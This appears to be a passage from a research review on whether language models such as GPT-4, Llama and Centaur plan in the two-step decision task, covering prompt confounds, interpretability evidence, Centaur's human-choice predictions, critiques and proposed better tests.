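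A model might even follow the rule by copying. In another experiment, Binz and Schulz noticed that GPT-3 tended to choose options it had seen more often, which they attributed partly to its training in predicting text. Suppose a model finds the latest line that ends in treasure and copies a planet from it. Copying the planet in the ship's name would make it repeat rewarded choices, as a direct reward learner does, while copying the planet of arrival would make it switch after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner does. The planet of arrival is closer to the word "treasures" in each line.

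The rule can score much higher than a planner. A simple measure of the interaction is

(stay after common reward − stay after rare reward) − (stay after common failure − stay after rare failure)

For the planner in the worked trial that introduced the task, this is (0.62 − 0.38) − (0.38 − 0.62) = 0.48. A player who always follows the rule about names gets (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2, the highest possible value.

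Temperature 0 makes this problem worse. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.55 to the planet the rule recommends. If it chose at random with these probabilities, the measure would be 0.2. At temperature 0 it always chooses the more probable planet, so the measure rises to 2. People's choices are noisy, so GPT-4's higher score may mean only that its choices were more consistent than theirs, whatever strategy it was using.

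All this is an inference from the wording of the prompt. Neither study tested whether its models followed such a rule, and *CogBench*'s printed example contains a choice that doesn't fit it. The last trip in the example was on the ship to Y, but it ended at X and brought treasure, and the next choice is Y. Both the rule and a planner would favour X. This single choice, which may be there only to illustrate the format, is weak evidence of how the models usually behaved. The inference probably also applies to GPT-3, because Binz and Schulz describe the same ships and *CogBench* followed their methods.

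The names arguably make the test fairer, because "the spaceship to planet X" is a plain description of where a ship goes. A player who reads it, sees treasure at X and boards that ship to get there is using a model of the task. Feher da Silva and Hare also told people, in the magic carpet story they used to improve their instructions, that each carpet was meant for a particular mountain, and they regarded the larger interactions that followed as evidence of better planning. It would be odd to credit people but not a language model for understanding such a statement.

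This prompt can't show whether a model understood the statement, because a model that predicts where the ship will go would make the same choices after all four kinds of trial as one that merely matches the planet's name to the treasure. The carpet story required more of people, who still had to connect each carpet with its mountain.

The effects of size and prompting also fit both readings. A larger model might be better at planning or at picking out the relevant words in a long list. A model told to state the key principles might write that ships usually reach the planet they are named after, or just that it should go where the treasure was. The researchers allowed up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words) for each answer, so the written reasoning might have helped distinguish these possibilities, but *CogBench* reports only the change in score.

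### What the score leaves out

By the end of a game, the prompt lists 19 earlier trips, but *CogBench*'s regression uses only the latest one. A lagged regression could show whether a model also used older trips. It wouldn't solve the problem of the names, though, because a model could count how often each planet had brought treasure and choose the name with the better record. Its choices would then show the planning pattern over several trials, as a planner's do.

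The regression also lacks the "correct" predictor, which would prevent a direct reward learner from appearing to plan. This omission is probably the least important, because the false interaction it corrects is tiny when reward probabilities are like those of the original task.

Neither Binz and Schulz nor Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted rival strategies to the two-step choices, whereas Ji-An and colleagues considered five model-free and 12 model-based models in just one of their analyses. Such a comparison would still have to include a strategy that matches the names of options to those of destinations. This strategy is not among the usual candidates because psychologists don't normally name an option after its destination.

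Finally, the ships' usual routes never changed. If the ship to X had begun to fly mostly to Y, matching names would have become a bad strategy, and a planner could have adjusted. Because the routes were fixed and the names were accurate, a model never had to learn from experience where the ships went.

### Error signals inside Llama

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity while it plays. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. In their version of the task, going left always led to an apple and going right to an orange. A second choice between left and right then earned a fixed number of points. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds to help it explore. It often learned the best route,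 while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters performed at about chance.

The researchers compared Llama's choices with three models: Q-learning, a model-free method that passes value back from later steps to earlier ones; a model that learned only from immediate rewards; and a model that repeated frequent choices. Q-learning fitted best. The model that learned only from immediate rewards could not have explained Llama's first choices, because the first step never earned any points. So the comparison shows that Llama took later points into account when it made its first choice. The researchers did not include a planning model, which would also have taken later points into account.

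They then looked for the temporal difference error, the kind of reward prediction error that Q-learning uses. Each of Llama's 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers at each word, which are hard to interpret individually. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses these numbers as a combination of a few active features. One feature in layer 34 correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learning model's temporal difference errors. It also changed abruptly, as the errors did, when the researchers altered the points or the routes partway through a game.

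To test whether Llama used this feature, the researchers switched it off while Llama played. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to the errors in the same layer did not make its choices less like Q-learning's. When the researchers held the error feature at a strongly negative value, later layers tracked values and errors less well. These results are good evidence that a signal resembling a prediction error helps Llama learn from points.

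But this is not evidence for or against planning. A planner also has to learn how many points each second choice earns, and it can do so from prediction errors, so disrupting them would make its choices worse too. Because the routes were certain, the game also had no rare transitions that could distinguish planning from model-free learning.

A small change to the experiment would make the error feature more informative. Suppose the best choice at the apple has been worth 5 points, and both a planner and a Q-learner value going left at 5. The researchers now start one or more rounds directly at the apple, until Llama has learned that the best choice there is worth 9 points. Then they return it to the beginning. A planner would value going left at 9 straight away and would have almost no error on reaching the apple. A simple Q-learner would still value going left at 5, so it would have an error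 of about 4 on arrival. (If the Q-learner also replayed its earlier moves, as some agents do, it could correct the value before the next round.)

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a long list of object names, generated by a random walk through a network of 15 connected objects, and had it predict the next name. Llama's internal features correlated more strongly with a successor representation, a stored prediction of which objects tend to follow over the longer term, than with a table of single-step transitions (maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). Switching off a related error feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible accuracy was 25%.

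Llama can therefore learn something like a map from a list of events. In the two-step task, a successor agent makes the same choices as a planner, so this kind of knowledge could in principle lead to a high planning score. However, Llama made no choices while it read the list, and the experiment doesn't show that it uses what it learned to choose between routes.

### Newer models

The language models in these studies are now several generations old. Many current ones are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Nobody seems to have published a test of how models from 2025 and 2026 choose in the two-step task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, for example, instead uses language models to propose explanations of people's choices in the task.

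The closest recent comparison, *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Mattar, Tomov and co-authors, 2026), studied people and leading reasoning models as they learned unfamiliar video games, where players had to discover the rules and plan several steps ahead. It also compared the reasoning models with model-free and model-based agents on how well they played, how closely they matched human learning and how well they predicted human players' brain activity. These games demand much more planning than the two-step task, but they don't isolate the response to a rare transition.

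Other evidence suggests that reasoning models would do well in the two-step task. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates two parts of a decision, gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but only modestly the choice of evidence. A reasoning model should therefore be good at working out from a list of trips which planet is currently better. A latent-state strategy needs this same ability, so a high interaction coefficient would not show that the model predicted where each ship would go.

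A model may also respond to the list in a way unlike either kind of reinforcement learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies models given a plain record of past attempts and their rewards, as in *CogBench*. According to its full title, such learning is closer to ordinary in-context learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. If a model imitated the choices in its record, it would tend to repeat them after both wins and losses. That tendency would not create a reward-by-transition interaction, but it could make an existing one harder to detect.

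### A test with neutral names

A better test could use Akam and colleagues' reduced task, with its 80/20 transitions and rewards, and present it as a choice between two ships that fly to two planets. The ships are named with letters such as V and M, the planets with unrelated letters such as Z and P, and the letters change from game to game. The model is told in the prompt that each ship usually flies to one planet, but not which one.

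*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) already includes such a prompt, based on Kool and colleagues' redesigned task, with ships called V, X, M and D and planets called Z and P. The study uses the prompt to predict people's choices, but researchers could also use it to have a language model make its own choices.

Neutral names would leave a model little opportunity to use a fixed rule. If the prompt lists 40 trips with ships picked at random, it contains only about five outcomes for each of the eight values that a reward-as-cue learner needs to estimate. The average of five outcomes typically varies by about 0.22 through chance, as much as the difference the learner has to detect. The same 40 trips include about 20 flights by each ship, easily enough to show where each one usually goes. A model could still work out a rule from the flights and then follow it, so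 the experiment needs further conditions.

Language models also allow a control that is impossible with people or animals. Researchers can show a model the same 40 trips many times and change only the last line, so that V reaches Z or P and finds treasure or junk. They can measure how often the model chooses V after each version, from its answer probabilities or from repeated answers at a temperature above 0. The model's preference before the last trip is the same in all four versions, so a direct reward learner could not produce a false interaction. Editing older lines in the same way would show how far back trips still affect the model's choice.

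A second set of games would use misleading names. The "ship to Z" would usually fly to P, and the "ship to P" to Z. A model that matches names would show the reverse of the planning pattern. For example, if it boarded the "ship to Z", reached P by the common transition and found treasure, it would switch to the "ship to P".

A planner might also assume at first that the names are accurate, but it should soon revise that assumption. If it starts with a 90% probability that they are accurate, the odds are 9 to 1. Each flight to the wrong planet is four times as likely if the names are misleading, so two such flights reduce the odds to 9 to 16, or a probability of 36%. From then on, its choices should show the normal planning pattern, whereas a model that matches names would never make this change.

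The last condition is an announced transition reversal in a game with neutral names. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a two-step task with such explicitly signalled reversals. Suppose ship V has usually flown to Z, and Z has recently given a lot of treasure. Before the next choice, the prompt includes an announcement that the two ships have exchanged routes or, in control games, colours. Only the first choice after the announcement counts, because a model could learn a new rule from later results.

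| Strategy | Neutral names | Misleading names | First choice after routes are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching planet names | No interaction | Reversed planning pattern | No preference |
| Direct reward learning | No interaction | No interaction | V |
| Reward-as-cue, once learned | Planning pattern from the last trip only | Planning pattern from the last trip only | V |
| Latent-state with a fixed response | Planning pattern over several trips | Planning pattern over several trips | V |
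| Planning | Planning pattern over several trips | Possibly reversed at first, then the planning pattern | M |

A successor agent would also choose M if it could apply the announcement to its stored predictions. To distinguish it from a planner, researchers would have to add a stop between the ships and the planets, then announce a change only to the routes beyond that stop.

If a model chooses M after the routes change and V after the colours change, it can use information about the routes when it has to. It might still have relied on a simpler strategy before the announcement made the routes important.

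Researchers could also test whether a reasoning model's written reasoning affects its choice. If a model writes that V usually flies to Z and then chooses V, they could change the sentence to say that V usually flies to P, delete everything after it and let the model continue. A model that relies on the prediction should now tend to choose M. If it still chooses V, its choice may not depend on the written prediction, or the model may have checked the sentence against the list of trips and corrected it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the listed flights to match the edited sentence.

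## Centaur and models trained to predict human choices

Unlike GPT-3 and the models in CogBench, whose own choices researchers compared with people's, Centaur is a language model trained directly on people's choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. They wanted a single model that could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and the two-step task was one of their main tests.

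### Training and predictive fit

Each text in Psych-101 follows one participant through a whole session, with the instructions, every choice and every result. Centaur gave a probability to each possible response, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to make the participant's real response more probable. Training counted only the predictions of these responses, not of the instructions or rewards. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

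Each model's score is its average negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the real choice, averaged over choices. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. On participants left out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44 across experiments, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models designed for the particular tasks.

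For the two-step task, the researchers used choices from Feher da Silva and Hare's magic carpet version. Psych-101 includes two-step experiments about spaceships but none about carpets, so Centaur had to apply what it had learned to a new story. It scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the hybrid model and 0.63 for Llama. These scores correspond to average probabilities of about 0.60, 0.54 and 0.53, respectively, for the choices participants made.

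The comparison put the hybrid model at a disadvantage. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, point out that its parameters came from a spaceship experiment and were not refitted for participants who played the carpet version. A version fitted to other participants in Feher da Silva and Hare's data scored 0.59. Even that version used one planning weight for everyone, whereas Centaur could adjust its predictions to each participant based on their earlier trials.

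Daw and colleagues fitted the hybrid model to each person separately in 2011, and it also reached an average probability of about 0.60, although they used different data and scored the model on the same choices they had fitted it to. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from adapting to individuals rather than from a strategy that the hybrid model lacks.

### Why Centaur's planning weights look human

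Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text, and estimated how model-based each simulated session was. The estimates ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, with mixtures in between, as they did for people. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time because small errors could build up over a session.

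Centaur's developers make fairly limited claims about how it works. They present it as a model that predicts and simulates behaviour, and call building such a model an important step towards a unified theory of cognition. They also report that its internal activity became more aligned with human brain activity. They don't claim to have found a planner or a model-free learner inside it. However, they describe the simulated sessions as ones in which "learning is purely model-free, purely model-based, and mixtures thereof", which goes beyond their evidence because that evidence consists only of choices.

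A model that copies people's choices well enough will reproduce their planning weights whatever it computes. The probability of a whole session is

P(session) = P(each choice, given everything before it) × P(each result, given everything before it)

with each term multiplied over all the choices or results in the session. The game determines the second term, which is the same for people and for Centaur. Training brings Centaur's version of the first term closer to people's. If the two matched exactly, Centaur would be as likely to produce any given session as a randomly chosen participant. Any number calculated from the sessions would then have the same distribution for both, including the reward-by-transition interaction and the fitted w. Centaur could arrive at its probabilities by planning, by inferring a latent state, or by looking them up in an impossibly large table of human sessions.

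This also explains the spread of weights. Suppose half of all participants are planners, who stay with probability 0.38 after a rewarded rare transition, and half are direct reward learners, who stay with probability 0.78. (These are the figures from the first worked example, applied to every such trial for simplicity.) A model should stay with probability 0.58 when the choices so far don't show which kind of participant it is imitating.

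If the model happens to stay, the text looks more like a reward learner's session. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is one rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so the model should stay with probability 0.65 after the next rewarded rare transition. If the model had switched instead, that probability would be 0.48. As these differences accumulate, each session settles into one pattern, and about half the sessions end up with high planning weights and half with low ones.

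The same doubt applies to the weights (w) that the hybrid model assigns to people. If a participant got a high w by using a latent-state strategy, Centaur would learn to continue that kind of session and would also get a high w.

### An attempt to match Centaur without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that it is a fallacy to infer from human-like performance that a model works as people do. As part of LAPITHS, their framework for assessing such claims, they tried to match Centaur's two-step score with five general-purpose language models, without training them on Psych-101.

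The models got information about the task through retrieval, in which a program finds a relevant passage in a stored file and adds it to the prompt. The researchers tested each model on 150 trials with two choices each. For each of the 300 human decisions, they queried the model 150 times and used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Source of the probabilities |
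|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | Calculated by the model |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 | Share of 150 answers |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 | Share of 150 answers |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.55 | Share of 150 answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 | Share of 150 answers |
| DeepSeek R1 with retrieval | 0.58 | Share of 150 answers |
| Hybrid model | 0.61 | Calculated by the model |
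| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | Calculated by the model |

Llama 4 Maverick was not significantly worse than Centaur (p ≈ 0.095), but the other four models were. Da Pelo and colleagues caution that the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable. They also call their significance tests approximate, because they worked out the spread of Centaur's scores from a published confidence interval.

The difference in method matters because the researchers set the temperature to 0 and relied on the small inconsistencies that hosted models still show. At that setting, nearly all of a model's answers should be its most probable one, so the share of matching answers doesn't estimate the model's probability.

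For each trial, the retrieved file also listed where each ship would go and which aliens would give treasure, which no participant knew. The prompt told the model to base its choice on the file. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards, the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose model can match Centaur using only what the participants knew. The argument about mechanism is still sound, because it doesn't depend on the experiment.

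Other critics suspected that Centaur mainly exploits patterns in the sequence of choices and largely ignores the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports an independent test of this, in which researchers trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. With enough trainable weights, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. The researchers then removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, eight of the models kept on average 84% of their advantage over guessing. When vague phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and won, they did slightly worse than guessing.

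This is good evidence that the models use those details, although scores below chance suggest that the altered texts also confused them. It doesn't show which strategy they use in the two-step task, because a direct reward learner needs reward information as much as a planner does. The researchers say that such models explain nothing about how people generate a choice. They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people are, and therefore how much an explicit theory could still improve.

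### Whether planning needs a transition table

Da Pelo and colleagues also rated Centaur against a list of requirements for doing the two-step task as people do, and gave it an overall plausibility score of 0.42 out of 1. They gave it no credit for model-based evaluation because it has no explicit representation of the transition probabilities and computes its choice probabilities in a single pass through the network.

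A planner doesn't have to store the transition probabilities as a table. With 70/30 transitions, its preference for A is 0.4 times the difference between the values of *a* and *b*, which a network could compute with a single connection of strength 0.4. Finding that connection would not show that the network plans, because a latent-state strategy with a fixed response could use the same connection. The two strategies differ after the network is told that the routes have been swapped. Only a planner would then change 0.4 to −0.4, however it stores the number.

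Centaur might represent the routes in a less obvious form. Demircan and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, which is closely related to the model Centaur is based on, developed features resembling transition probabilities and longer-term predictions while it read lists of objects. Da Pelo and colleagues did not look for such features in Centaur. They also did not credit Centaur with learning from feedback, because its weights stay fixed during the game. However, Wang and colleagues' networks learned from rewards through their activity alone, with their weights fixed.

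The judgement about transitions has a large effect on the rating. Under the researchers' formula, full credit for model-based evaluation would raise Centaur's overall score from 0.42 to about 0.59, above the range of 0.32 to 0.51 that they found when they varied the importance of each requirement. Centaur may not deserve that credit, but deciding this would require testing how it responds to changed routes or looking for the routes in its internal activity.

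### Predicting brain activity

Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people from the 2023 imaging study by Feher da Silva and Hare's group. Each person had made 300 choices in either the magic carpet version of the task or a version with abstract symbols. Binz and colleagues recorded Centaur's internal activity before each choice and after each result, and used it to predict activity in each region of each person's brain. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's (p ≤ 0.001), with a correlation of about 0.37 at best. The variables of a traditional cognitive model gave considerably worse predictions.

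These predictions don't necessarily reflect how people decide. Someone in a scanner reads the screen, presses a key and sees a result, and a text describing the trial contains much of the same information. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) predicted the brain activity of 10 people during the two-step task in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. Their method reached a correlation of 0.355, and BERT, an older language model, reached 0.339. BERT was not trained to make or predict choices in experiments, so a model can reach most of this correlation without a theory of choice.

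Centaur's improvement over Llama is more interesting, because both models were given the same text. But a model that better predicts a person's choices should also better predict their brain activity during those choices, whatever strategy the model or the person uses.

Da Pelo and colleagues questioned the brain evidence in another way. They gave three language models examples of activity values for 14 brain regions and asked them to predict the values at each decision. The predictions correlated with the human activity values at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

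These figures measure agreement across regions at a single decision, whereas Centaur's measure agreement across decisions in a single region. Some regions, such as those for vision, are more active than others throughout the task. The prompt's two example profiles, one for each step of a trial, correlate at 0.89. A model could therefore get a high score by copying an example every time, without predicting how activity changes from trial to trial. The researchers acknowledge that copying may explain part of the agreement and that their figures are not comparable with Centaur's.

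### New models that start from the hybrid

Researchers have begun to use language models to look for patterns in people's choices that the hybrid model misses. Sun and colleagues sorted a language model's internal features into groups and described what each group appeared to do. They then selected participants whose two-step choices a language model had predicted better than the hybrid model did, and identified the groups of features linked to the better predictions. Software agents used the descriptions to propose changes to the hybrid model and write them as code.

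The resulting model lets the balance between planning and model-free learning change during the session, so that in effect w can differ from trial to trial. It also has terms for omitted responses, the player's history and rule-like switching. The researchers tested it on two new data sets using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower:

| Model | AIC, 206 participants | AIC, 100 participants |
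|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Model developed from choices alone | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Model developed with NeuroCogMap | 262.45 | 465.95 |

If these are averages per participant, as their size suggests, the new model gives participants' choices about 1.3% more probability per trial than the hybrid does in the first data set and 1.6% more in the second, after the penalty. The descriptions of internal features seem to have helped, since the agents did worse with the choices alone. But the comparison tests all the new terms together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

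The three models compared included neither a latent-state strategy nor a reward-as-cue rule, although the term for rule-like switching might capture some of the same behavior. A changing planning weight could be a sign of a latent-state strategy. Suppose a player's preference depends on its belief about which state is better, and the states give rewards 80% and 20% of the time. A loss in *a* then lowers the probability that *a* is better from 0.5 to 0.2 if the player is undecided, but only from 0.97 to 0.89 if the player already strongly favors *a*.

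A planner with a fixed learning rate does the opposite, because a loss reduces a high value by more than a low one. A hybrid model might therefore fit this player better if w could change with the player's certainty, even though the player used the same strategy throughout.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* describes a freer search. Its program, DisCo, uses a language model to write candidate models of people's choices as short pieces of code, tests them, and then uses the language model to write variations on the best. The researchers applied DisCo to data from the 548 people in the first of Gillan and colleagues' 2016 online experiments. They fitted each candidate model to a person's first 100 trials and scored it on the last 100 using BIC, which usually penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC does.

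On participants kept out of the search, simplified versions of the model-free learner and the hybrid scored 257.9 and 255.2. Searches averaged 221.3 when they started from the hybrid and 221.2 when they started from the model-free learner. The best model from the model-free start is a model-free learner whose values all shrink by a constant factor after each trial. It does not plan, because it never uses the transition probabilities. A score of 221 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.60 for each choice, compared with 0.55 for the simplified hybrid.

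The 548 people may still have been planning. The simplified hybrid lacked the perseveration term and the eligibility trace of the 2011 version, and shrinking values can partly mimic perseveration. If values shrink by a fifth after each trial, an option worth 0.5 falls to 0.16 after five trials without being chosen, while rewards keep raising the value of the option the player keeps choosing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from restoring perseveration, which the researchers had removed. A model without planning could also predict most choices well but fail to predict those that follow rewarded rare transitions, which make up only about 15% of trials.

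The best model found by searching from the hybrid kept w and added shrinking values and a term that changes the tendency to repeat the last first-step choice after a loss. Across five searches from the hybrid, w was consistently lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQ scores. So w captures a repeatable difference between people, though that difference could lie in how well they infer which state is better.

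The searches started from an empty model, the model-free learner or the hybrid, and never from a latent-state or reward-as-cue model. The language model could have written either kind, but none of the published best models is one. This is only weak evidence against those strategies, because each search tried 200 candidates and built on its starting point. A model can also score well without being sensible. The searches from the empty model averaged 240.5, better than the simplified hybrid, yet the best model they produced uses the same two numbers as values for the second-step states and for the options within them. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by starting some searches from a latent-state model and a reward-as-cue rule, and by including perseveration in every starting model.
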